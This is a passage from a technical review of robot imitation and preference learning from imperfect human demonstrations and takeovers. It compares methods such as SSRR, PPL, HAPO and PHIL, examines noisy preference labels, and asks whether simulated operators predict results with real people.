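Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, found a flaw in D-REX. Its loss uses only the order of the noise levels, not their size. For three runs at different noise levels, they prove that the loss is lowest when the middle run's return is exactly halfway between the other two. D-REX would therefore learn the same return for a run with 1% noise as for one with 50%.

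Their method, SSRR, estimates the whole relationship between noise and performance. It uses an existing algorithm to learn a rough reward and policy from the demonstrations, adds different amounts of noise $\eta$ to the policy, and fits an S-shaped curve to the rough returns:

$$\sigma(\eta)=\frac{c}{1+e^{-k(\eta-x_0)}}+y_0$$

A new reward network then learns to minimise the squared difference between each run's total reward and the curve. For example, with $c=100$, $k=-10$, $x_0=0.3$ and $y_0=0$, the curve gives a return of about 95 at both 0% and 1% noise, but 12 at 50% noise. A purely ordinal method would treat a middle-ranked run the same whether it had 1% or 50% noise.

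On three simulated robots, the rewards SSRR learned correlated with the true reward at 0.94 to 0.97, compared with −0.02 to 0.85 for D-REX. Policies trained on SSRR's rewards earned roughly three times as much reward as the demonstrations, and those trained on D-REX's earned 1.4 to 1.9 times as much. But for both methods, the team picked from five learned rewards the one that best matched the true reward, which is impossible on a task whose true reward is unknown.

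Chen and colleagues also guided a real robot arm through five mediocre table-tennis strokes. After training, the robot's successful strokes returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations and with more spin, but about a quarter of its strokes failed.

Even with a well-fitted curve, random noise doesn't resemble a person's mistakes. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) point out in a follow-up, *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, that the damage depends on where the noise occurs, and that noise produces only some kinds of bad behaviour. A random movement in open space barely affects the peg robot, while the same movement at the hole could jam the peg. Noise also can't reproduce the behaviour of an operator who pauses and then takes a detour.

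### Where learned rewards fail

A reward learned from poor attempts must also score good attempts accurately, even though its training data included none. On Pong, T-REX's network learned to give longer games more reward, regardless of who was winning. On Hero, its reward extrapolated so poorly that the policy scored zero. The peg robot could fail in a similar way. If the better attempts all spent more time near the hole, the network might reward nearness itself, and a robot that hovered there until time ran out would get the highest total reward.

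*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) raises this as a general objection to both T-REX and D-REX, noting that a policy trained on a fixed learned reward can have trouble in states missing from the demonstrations. Optimising such a reward also takes a lot of practice. D-REX's simulated robots took a million steps, which would take about 28 hours at ten steps a second.

### Turning takeovers into comparisons

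Takeovers can provide comparisons in the states the robot reaches, without anyone having to rank examples. When the operator takes over at step 55 of the peg episode, the program can record both the operator's action and the one the robot was about to take, and label the operator's as better. PACT and OHP-RL use such pairs alongside a task reward.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, use them without one. Their method, PPL, shows the operator where the robot is heading, so the operator can take over before anything goes wrong. It then assumes that the operator's preference would also hold a little further along the predicted path. If the operator chooses $a^{+}$ over the robot's $a^{-}$, PPL records the same preference in the current state and in each of the next $L$ states the robot would have reached by repeating its action. The loss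 for each pair is

$$-\ln\sigma\big(\beta\ln\pi(a^{+}\mid s)-\beta\ln\pi(a^{-}\mid s)\big),\qquad \beta=0.1$$

where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, but with the policy's own log-probabilities in place of predicted returns. PPL adds a standard cloning loss on the operator's actions.

With a larger $L$, the robot learns about more of the states it might drift into, but the operator's action becomes less suitable the further ahead PPL applies it. With $L=4$, a hesitant action at step 55 would also become the preferred action in four imagined states. Cai and colleagues prove a bound that accounts for both effects, and in their driving tests success peaked at $L=4$.

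With a person supervising a simulated car, PPL reached the destination in 76% of test episodes after 10,000 training steps, 2,900 of them under human control. PVP was the best of the other methods, with 46% success and 4,900 human steps. In further tests, a trained policy took the operator's place:

| Version of PPL | Success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 81% |
| Random actions in place of the robot's rejected ones | 38% |
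| Cloning loss only | 42% |
| Preference loss only | 4% |

The comparison with the robot's real mistakes clearly helps, but preferences alone were almost useless. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that PPL assumes the operator always knows and performs the best action, and that they tested it only in simulation.

### Good and bad steps without pairs

A pair needs two actions from the same state, and a robot that has knocked something over can't go back and try the alternative. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, avoid the problem with HAPO, a method for VLA models that needs only a label for each step. It marks the ten steps before a takeover as undesirable and all other steps, including the operator's, as desirable. Training then maximises

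$$v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma(\rho-z_0) & \text{for desirable steps}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(z_0-\rho) & \text{for undesirable steps}\end{cases}\qquad \rho=\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid o)}$$

$\rho$ compares the action's probability under the new policy with its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the policy before this round of training. The term $z_0$ measures how much the two policies differ overall. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ concentrate training on desirable actions that the policy predicts badly and on undesirable actions that its predictions are still close to.

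In the peg episode, the ten-step window would cover steps 45 to 54 and leave the first five steps of the drift marked as desirable. The operator's hesitation would also be marked as desirable, and could even get extra weight because a policy that doesn't hesitate would predict it badly.

On four simulated arm tasks, HAPO raised average success from 40.5% to 48%, while DAgger and Sirius both fell slightly below the starting policy. Without its adaptive weights, HAPO averaged 44.5%, and nearly all of that 3.5-point drop came from a single coffee-making task. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose bad examples were made by adding random noise to the robot's actions, averaged 37%. This suggests that artificial mistakes are a poor substitute for real ones here too.

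In one test, a real robot arm had to fit a square piece over a stick. HAPO succeeded in 85% of 20 trials, compared with 65% for both the starting policy and DAgger. When the stick was in unfamiliar positions, the rates fell to 55% for HAPO, 25% for the starting policy and 10% for DAgger. HAPO probably benefits from staying close to the earlier policy as well as from the labels.

### Earlier takeovers make better pairs

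PHIL, which Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, brings PPL's preview to real robots. The operator wears a headset that draws the robot's planned path in the room, up to 1.5 seconds ahead. During a takeover, the policy keeps producing plans, and the program pairs each rejected plan $A^{-}$ with the 30 actions that actually followed from the same state, $A^{+}$. It leaves out the last plan before the operator lets go, since the operator evidently found that one acceptable. If $\ell(A)$ is the policy's usual imitation loss on a sequence of actions, the loss for each pair is

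$$-\ln\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(A^{-})-\ell(A^{+})]\big)$$

PHIL also continues behavior cloning on the original demonstrations. Across four real tasks, with five episodes of corrections each time, it averaged 70.3% success, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger. With a pretrained VLA model on three of the tasks, PHIL averaged 76.9% and HG-DAgger 57.8%.

In those comparisons, only PHIL used the headset. To separate the headset's effect from the learning method's, Jiang and colleagues trained both PHIL and HG-DAgger on early corrections made with the preview, on ordinary corrections made without it, and on a mixture. Each success rate comes from 25 trials.

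| Task | HG-DAgger: ordinary | HG-DAgger: early | HG-DAgger: mixed | PHIL: ordinary | PHIL: early | PHIL: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up banana | 56% | 56% | 60% | 48% | 56% | 16% |
| Fold towel | 48% | 40% | 52% | 36% | 68% | 20% |
| Cook carrot | 24% | 28% | 36% | 24% | 52% | 0% |
| Put lemon in drawer | 20% | 36% | 60% | 16% | 40% | 12% |

With ordinary corrections, PHIL averaged 31%, less than HG-DAgger's 37%. PHIL did better only with early corrections, with 54% to HG-DAgger's 40%. HG-DAgger did best on the mixture, averaging 52%, while PHIL fell to 12%.

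The collapse probably happened because the two kinds of correction contradict each other. An operator who takes over late often has to back away from the hole first, so the preference pair favours backing away over going forward. An operator who takes over early from a similar position goes forward along a better line. HG-DAgger can learn both responses, but the preference loss pushes the policy away from whatever is marked as rejected. The loss can also fall because the rejected plan becomes less likely, even if the correction becomes no more likely. PHIL has no cloning loss to guard against this, and PPL's success fell to 4% when its cloning loss was removed.

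HG-DAgger policies trained on early corrections still made fewer unnecessary recovery movements, such as backing away when nothing was wrong, an advantage that success rates don't measure. Policies trained on ordinary corrections made 214 of these movements in 120 successful episodes, while those trained on early corrections made 21.

*PreferenceFlow* (2026) uses takeover pairs more cautiously. It trains a separate preference model on them, then uses that model to steer a frozen policy as the robot runs. Bad pairs can't damage the policy this way, though they can still misdirect the robot.

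### Comparisons from before the takeover

The robot's behaviour before a takeover can supply pairs too. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) tested several ways to build them, using 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot arm as it moved objects. One was to assume that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the person stepped in, so each moment ranks above the next. Another was to assume that it improved up to a peak and then got worse. A third was to compare the correction with the robot's planned path, either as a whole or at 30 matching points.

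From each set, a network learns a value $V$ for the robot's behaviour by minimising

$$-\ln\Phi\!\left(\frac{V(x^{+})-V(x^{-})}{0.1}\right)$$

where $x^{+}$ is the better moment in the pair and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution that MILE also uses. The 0.1 allows for some noise in people's judgement. If the better moment's value is higher by 0.1, the model expects people to agree with that order 84% of the time.

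The peak rule fits the peg episode better because the approach was sound until step 39, while the steady-decline rule treats the whole approach as getting worse. On the real data, however, steady decline was better both at inferring where the person wanted the object to go and at predicting when they would step in. In the tuning runs, its best predictions of that time were off by 0.94 seconds on average. When each set of pairs was used alone, the pairs comparing the correction with the planned path at matching points were best for inferring the goal, and those comparing the two whole paths were worst.

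The combined pairs worked about as well for people whose corrections the network had never seen. But Wang and Fitzgerald also used the true goal as a training target, so the goal results don't come from the preferences alone. They did not train a robot with the learned values, so it is unclear whether these pairs would improve its behaviour.

### Can takeover pairs take the robot past the operator?

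T-REX can do better than its examples because it trains on poor attempts of varying quality and learns what makes some better than others. Takeover pairs always rank the operator's behaviour higher. They can teach the peg robot that the detour is better than the drift, but no pair shows that a short detour is better than a long one, so they don't guide the robot towards the direct route. PPL's theory therefore measures how far the policy falls short of the operator. In the driving test, the person succeeded 95% of the time and PPL 76%.

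A program could rank whole interventions, for instance by how quickly they finished, and learn a reward from the ranking. This would bring back T-REX's ability to extrapolate, along with the risk that the reward is wrong in situations no intervention covered.

### When many of the pairs are wrong

All these methods assume that the operator's action is usually better than the robot's. In *Q-OIL*, this was true of only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections, so by that measure 30 to 48% of single-action pairs would be in the wrong order. Comparing longer stretches should be more reliable. The hesitation at step 55 may be worse than the robot's next action, but the 30 steps that follow it are surely better than 30 more steps of drifting.

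Wrongly ordered pairs shrink the learned difference between two scores, and reverse it if they outnumber the correctly ordered ones. If a fraction $q$ of the pairs in some state are in the right order, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the two scores differ by $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. This difference is 1.73 when 85% of the pairs are right, 0.84 at 69.9% and 0.07 at 51.8%. A difference of 0.07 still gives the correct order, but a network's other errors can easily obscure it.

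T-REX's performance on a simulated one-legged robot held up until about 15% of the pairs were labeled wrong. Brown and colleagues also paid online workers to compare videos of Atari games. They used the most common of six answers for each pair, but only 63 to 88% of the resulting labels were right, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that human labels for two sets of simulated hand movements were even less accurate, contradicting the true reward in 55% and 60% of pairs. When the team flipped labels at random on other tasks, every preference method got worse as the error rate approached half.

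If the error rate $\epsilon$ is known, a learner can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version of DPO's loss that does this:

$$L_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,L-\epsilon\,L_{\text{flipped}}}{1-2\epsilon}$$

Here $L$ is the loss with the pair as labelled, and $L_{\text{flipped}}$ is the loss with the order reversed. On average, the second term cancels the effect of the wrong labels. But the division magnifies random variation, by a factor of 2.5 when 30% of pairs are mislabelled and about 28 when 48.2% are. According to the guide, most real error rates are between 5% and 20%, well below the rate *Q-OIL* implies for takeovers.

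*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) instead uses losses whose values for the two possible orders of a pair add up to a constant $K$. If the average loss on correct labels is $R$, flipping each label with probability $\epsilon$ changes it to $(1-2\epsilon)R+\epsilon K$. The same policy therefore minimises both, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, and the method doesn't need a value for $\epsilon$. *TREND* (2025) trains three reward networks that filter out suspicious labels for one another. It achieved high success rates on simulated arm tasks with up to 40% of the labels wrong, but it also used a few expert demonstrations, which a clumsy operator may not be able to provide.

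These remedies work best when errors are scattered at random. They would fail with the operator who misleads SiLRI by always hesitating beside the hole. Even if the overall error rate were only 20%, the robot would confidently learn the wrong order there. Finding such a mistake requires evidence from outside the pairs, such as the task reward. Mo and colleagues weigh each preference with a critic based on that reward.

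## Do tests with simulated operators predict results with real people?

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from experiments that used only simulated operators. Researchers often use them because they make large comparisons practical. *Q-OIL*, for example, compares seven methods on three simulated tasks, with three training runs of 100,000 steps each. At ten steps a second, a person would need 175 hours to supervise all the runs, and would probably become more skilled or more tired during that time. A program behaves the same way throughout, and researchers can set its skill level in advance. However, its results carry over to people only if its faults are similar to theirs.

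### When it takes over and what it does

Every simulated operator needs a rule for when to take over. The simplest rule is to take over at random. Under most other rules, the operator takes over in response to a bad action, meaning one that is clearly less valuable than the operator's own or one that a trained expert would hardly ever choose. Under a newer kind of rule, the operator takes over when progress stalls.

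Researchers must also choose how the simulated operator acts. It can follow a nearly optimal policy or a weaker trained one, or it can take optimal actions with random errors added. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) used random errors to imitate clumsy demonstrators. These demonstrators control the robot throughout, so they need no takeover rule.

| Design | Takes over | Acts with |
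|---|---|---|
| RLIF, by Luo and colleagues | At random, or mostly when the robot's action is worth clearly less than its own | Trained policies, from very poor to expert |
| MILE, by Korkmaz and Bıyık | More often the further the robot's expected action falls below its own, after allowing for effort | A trained expert |
| PVP4Real, by Peng and colleagues | When a trained expert would choose the robot's action with a probability below 0.05 | That expert, which succeeds about 80% of the time |
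| GAINS, by Zhang and colleagues | When a real person decides | A trained expert |
| *Q-OIL* | Mostly after progress has stalled or reversed | A half-trained policy that succeeds 50 to 70% of the time |
| Counter-BC, by Sagheb and Losey | Controls the robot throughout | Optimal actions plus random errors |

In all of these designs, the simulated operator steers as well in the first step of a takeover as in any other. The designs don't model the time a person takes to get a feel for the arm, so they are very unlikely to reproduce the seven hesitant steps of the peg episode. The automatic takeover rules also respond almost immediately unless the experimenter adds a delay, as Pronovost and colleagues did with the lunar lander.

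### What eight people did at the controls

To check these assumptions, *Q-OIL* recorded eight people supervising a simulated arm while HIL-SERL trained it. All had controlled robots remotely before. The tasks were lifting a block, moving a can and fitting a square nut onto a rod. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 transitions, around 40,000 of them under human control. Participants watched two camera views and steered with a 3D mouse. To keep the experiment manageable, the study fixed the arm's starting position and the goal, and removed rotation from the controls.

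The team then trained a strong reference policy and critic for each task, and used them to score the corrections. If the only reward is 1 for success, an action that reaches the goal in $n$ steps has a Q-value of about $\gamma^n$, so a Q-value can be converted back into a number of steps. An action's suboptimality score is

$$\text{Subopt}(s,a)=\frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^{*})},\qquad n(s,a)=\frac{\ln Q^{*}(s,a)}{\ln\gamma}$$

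where $a^{*}$ is the reference policy's action and $Q^{*}$ the reference critic. With a discount factor of 0.99, a Q-value of 0.818 means 20 steps to the goal and one of 0.786 means 24. If the first belongs to the best action and the second to the operator's, the operator's action scores 1.2.

Human demonstrations of the same tasks averaged 1.91, and corrections averaged 3.16. People therefore seem to steer worse when they take over than when they do the whole task themselves. This is plausible because a takeover starts from the robot's mistake.

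A second score covers whole takeovers. It is the number of steps closer to the goal the robot got, as estimated by the reference critic, divided by the length of the takeover in steps. A score of 1 matches an expert's pace. In the peg episode, a good operator could have seated the peg in 28 steps from the takeover and the actual operator needed 36, so the score would be 0.78. In the study, 83.0% of takeover segments scored below 1, and 30.1% scored below zero, meaning the robot ended further from the goal than it started.

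These scores fit the earlier finding that the operator's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections, where chance would be 50%.

These figures make people look very clumsy, which may be partly an artifact of the reference critic. A score of 3.16 would mean that an action raised the number of remaining steps from 20 to 63. But one small movement can usually undo another, so a wrong one should add about two steps. Some of the high average could come from actions near the goal, where two extra steps may double the total, or from mistakes with lasting effects, such as dropping the can. Some of it could also be error, because the reference policy probably rarely encountered the awkward positions in which people take over. That would inflate the scores of corrections more than those of demonstrations.

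The critic may also give people low scores for having a different plan. The team found that participants and the final policies often solved a task in different ways, for instance by grasping an object from opposite sides. Both succeeded about 70 to 80% of the time. A critic trained mostly on right-hand grasps can give a low score to an action that makes sense for a left-hand one. The claim that corrections are often suboptimal is well supported, but I wouldn't read 3.16 as a measurement of how much longer people take.

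### People react to lost ground

Most simulated operators respond to the robot's latest action, but in the *Q-OIL* data that action explained very little. Relative to the best available action, the robot's action was worth nearly the same just before a takeover as at other times. The difference lay in the preceding steps: for every participant, the robot had made less progress before takeovers than elsewhere. The team turned this into a new rule for simulated operators:

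$$\Delta_t=V^{*}(s_t)-V^{*}(s_{t-k}),\qquad P(\text{takeover at step } t)=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{when } \Delta_t<\delta\\ \beta & \text{when } \Delta_t\ge\delta\end{cases}$$

Here $V^{*}$ is the value of a state according to the reference critic, so $\Delta_t$ is the robot's progress over the last $k$ steps. The robot counts as stuck when this progress is below $\delta$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the probabilities of a takeover when the robot is stuck and when it isn't, respectively. The team fitted a single set of values to all participants and tasks, and got $k=9$, $\delta=-0.158$ and $\alpha=0.599$. After taking over, the simulated operator keeps control for a duration drawn from the human data, excluding the longest quarter of takeovers.

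The team describes this as a response to stalled progress, but the fitted threshold is negative, so standing still isn't enough to cross it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state 36 steps from the goal has a value of 0.70. To cross the threshold, that value would have to fall below 0.54 within nine steps, which is equivalent to being 61 steps away. That seems closer to dropping the can than to hovering over it. In the peg episode, 15 steps of drift lengthen the shortest route from 25 steps to 28, which lowers the value only from 0.78 to 0.75. The fitted rule would classify the drift as normal unless the drift also made failure much more likely.

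The participants' instructions may also explain part of the finding. Participants were trained in an intervention protocol, and the paper says they stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the protocol told them to do that, the data partly show people following instructions.

The team tested three takeover rules on held-out human data. Precision is the share of predicted takeovers that happened, and recall is the share of actual takeovers that the rule predicted.

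| Takeover rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Bad action | 0.114 | 0.449 |
| Lack of progress | 0.175 | 0.606 |

The progress rule is the best of the three, but it still predicts real takeovers poorly. In 1,000 steps with 84 real takeovers, it would predict about 290 takeovers, 51 of them correctly.

The timing of people's corrections is also hard to predict on real robots. *When, Where, and What to Correct* trained a classifier to predict, from camera images and joint readings, whether an operator would make a correction within five steps. On a task of inserting a marker into a groove, it caught 17 of 36 corrections in episodes it had not seen. Its average precision was roughly 0.14, compared with 0.04 for guessing. The researchers expect such a classifier to vary with the operator.

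A simulated operator doesn't have to predict each takeover by a real person. If it steps in too early in one episode and too late in the next, much as a person would, a learning method may end up with similar data overall. It is more important that tests with the simulated operator lead researchers to the same conclusions as tests with real people.

### Would it pick the same winner?

To find out, the *Q-OIL* team ranked six methods by their final success rates with four people, who supervised the block and can tasks. It then repeated the comparison with three simulated operators, one for each takeover rule. All three used the same kind of half-trained policy for their corrections, so only the timing differed. The team measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation:

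$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^{2}}{n(n^{2}-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of methods and $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s two ranks. Identical rankings give 1. With six methods, swapping two neighbours gives 0.94.

The progress-based operator ranked the methods in the same order as tests with people, with a correlation of 1. The other two simulated operators changed the order. HIL-SERL did better when takeovers were random and worse under the bad-action rule, which favoured HG-DAgger. A team that tested only with the bad-action rule could therefore have overestimated how well cloning the corrections works with people. This is good evidence that the choice of simulated operator can change which method looks best.

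The perfect score is weaker evidence that the progress rule is right. A random ordering would have only a 1 in 720 chance of matching the human one, but some of the six methods are harder to tell apart than others. HIL-SERL and RLIF both failed to learn within the budget, so their order probably depends on small differences that a different four people might have reversed. Three of the others, Q-OIL, Q-OIL without its cloning term and BC+RL, are closely related. Ranking all six correctly takes some luck as well as a good model, and a correlation of 0.94 in a repeat would still be a good result.

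The test also used the same simulator, and apparently the same tasks, as the human data the team fitted the rule to, so the result can't show whether the rule would work for a humanoid robot or a car. A test can rank methods correctly and still get their success rates badly wrong, and those rates matter to anyone deciding whether a method is good enough to use.

RLIF shows that a method can get impressive results with poor simulated operators and still fail with real people. Its failure with these four people may have come from their timing or from the short practice time.

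### From weak to perfect corrections

The *Q-OIL* team also varied how well its simulated operator steered. It grouped trained policies into four tiers by how often they completed each task on their own:

| Tier | Lift block | Move can | Fit nut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 42% | 44% | 58% |
| Medium | 60% | 80% | 72% |
| High | 68% | 94% | 82% |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With perfect corrections, most of the methods quickly reached high success rates, and cloning methods such as HG-DAgger were competitive. As the corrections got worse, Q-OIL declined less than the other methods, and its lead was largest in the lowest tier of corrections.

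This is expected of methods that copy the operator, and it helps explain why Ai and colleagues found that plain HG-DAgger did so well when a program supplied the corrections. People seem to fall nearer the bottom of the table than the top. The team gave its standard simulated operator a success rate of 50 to 70% to match the rates it saw in people, and that range is roughly between the low and medium tiers.

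Zhang and colleagues compared GAINS with AWAC, which clones actions more strongly the better its critic rates them. When a trained expert supplied the corrections, AWAC matched GAINS on the two simpler simulated tasks, picking up a cube and opening a cabinet, but finished 63 percentage points behind on the box-pushing task. Good corrections can therefore make cloning competitive on an easy task but may not be enough on a long one. The box-pushing comparison may favour GAINS, however, because the team used GAINS to train the expert for that task.

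In a real-robot test where people decided when to intervene and steered the robot themselves, AWAC started well at picking up a spoon but then became unstable. Zhang and colleagues suspect that inaccurate value estimates reinforced poor grasps.

Success rate is also a narrow measure of an operator's quality. Someone who always completes the task but pauses for a second at each takeover would belong in the perfect tier, yet HG-DAgger would still learn the pause. A half-trained policy may fail often without ever hesitating. On ROVE's humanoid, copying people's corrections made the policy worse than it was at the start. Comparing real operators of different skill would give stronger evidence, but SiLRI's comparison included only two people.

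### Random noise is easier to learn from than human error

Adding random noise to good actions is an even simpler way to imitate a clumsy operator. It leaves out most of what makes human errors hard to handle, because random errors cancel out. A cloned policy that minimises squared error learns the average of the actions recorded in similar states. If each recorded action is the intended action $a^{*}$ plus an error $e_i$, the average of $n$ records is

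$$\bar a=a^{*}+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i$$

When the errors are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the last term is typically about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so it shrinks as the data grow. Errors that are always in the same direction don't average out, however much data there is. The table compares four operators who all intend to move the peg sideways at 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1. The fourth is willing to pass an obstruction on either side.

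| Fault | Recorded actions | Average of 100 | Average of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.4 | 0.50 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.004 |
| Hesitation | 0 in a fifth of records, otherwise 0.5 | 0.40 ± 0.02 | 0.40 ± 0.002 |
| Constant bias | Always 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Conflicting strategies | 0.5 or −0.5, equally often | 0.00 ± 0.05 | 0.00 ± 0.005 |

In the last three rows, more data reduces the policy's uncertainty but does not correct the wrong action. When strategies conflict, that action is to move straight into the obstruction.

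Sagheb and Losey found that noise can still do harm when data are scarce. They took 400 state-action pairs from a simulated expert on each of three tasks: crossing a road junction, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a racing car from images. To every action they added an error drawn uniformly from between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$, raising $\sigma$ from 0 to 1, the largest size an action could have. All the methods, including plain cloning and a method based on ILEED, performed about equally well without noise and got worse as it increased. On the racing task, every method was close to chance at the highest noise levels. With 400 examples spread over many states, there are few examples near each state over which to average out the noise.

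Their own method, Counter-BC, lost the least. It treats every action within a set distance of the recorded one as one the person might have meant, and trains the policy to choose confidently among them. This favours simple behaviour that stays consistent from one state to the next.

The type of noise affected which method performed best. BCND, an older method that favors the most common action, sometimes beat Counter-BC when the simulated expert acted perfectly apart from occasional random errors. With demonstrations from 20 real people, Counter-BC did best on average, both in simulation and when a real robot arm learned to play air hockey. Anyone who had tested only with occasional random errors might have chosen the wrong method for those people.

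Sagheb and Losey also compared their simulated demonstrators with the real ones. The average rewards were similar, at 13.1 and 12.3 on the junction task and 26.6 and 30.3 on the pole task. But they caution that this doesn't show that the errors had the same structure. Different errors, such as wobbling and hesitating, can earn the same reward but teach a robot very different things.

Whether noise in corrections averages out also depends on the kind of policy. Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2025), in *From Action Labels to Sets*, point out that expressive policies, which can represent several good actions at once, tend to fit each noisy correction separately. Their method, CLIC, accepts any action within a certain distance of the operator's, for example 80% of the gap between the operator's action and the robot's. If the robot chose 0 and the operator 0.5, CLIC would accept any action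 from 0.1 to 0.9, and further corrections would narrow the range. CLIC performed about as well as the best existing methods with accurate corrections, and was substantially more robust with noisy ones.

CLIC's guarantee requires each acceptable range to contain at least one good action, and an operator's hesitation can violate that condition. Suppose the robot was right to choose 0.5, but the operator, still learning to control the arm, held it at 0. The acceptable range would then run from −0.4 to 0.4 and exclude the robot's better action.

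*Hierarchical Policy Learning via Spectral Decomposition* (2026) simulates more human-like noise, with errors that drift from one step to the next, grow with the size of the movement and include short bursts of correction. Earlier policy designs fitted the clean data better but performed rather poorly with this noise. In the milder setting, though, the correlation between one step's drift and the next was only about 0.4 to 0.6. A correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.03 after five steps, or half a second on the peg robot. Such errors take roughly three times as many consecutive steps to average out as independent ones, but they do average out, unlike a habitual detour.

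Tests are more informative when they separate systematic faults from random ones. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) describes robots that learned with help from an automatic controller. The team used a badly tuned controller during training, and later added either a constant error to the controller's actions or random noise to the learner's observations. On one task, the method with the lowest score under clean conditions was the only one to keep a positive score under the two later faults. Testing with the badly tuned controller alone would not have revealed this. Mo and colleagues found a similar effect with a person at the controls. In OHP-RL's sandbag experiment, SiLRI's success fell by more than half when every correction was a retreat to safety.

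Simulated errors can also be too harsh. *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* (2022) used a program to guide a robot through a maze, with some of the program's waypoints replaced by wrong ones nearby. Each wrong waypoint stayed in place until the robot reached the next one. Heavy noise of this kind hurt performance significantly, but the researchers call it perhaps unrealistically bad, since a real teacher would probably notice the robot failing and correct the advice.

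A more direct approach is to learn the simulated operator from recordings of people. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) does this for robots exploring an area, using data from 27 participants. One model predicts where novices would send the robot, and another predicts where experts would. The program also draws a typical distance between the robot and its new target from each group's data and keeps it fixed for the whole run. A simulated novice therefore has a consistent habit, as a real novice might, and its effect doesn't average out within a run. But the recordings cover only one kind of task, and the team had to extend them by artificially varying the timing of the interventions and the robot's state.
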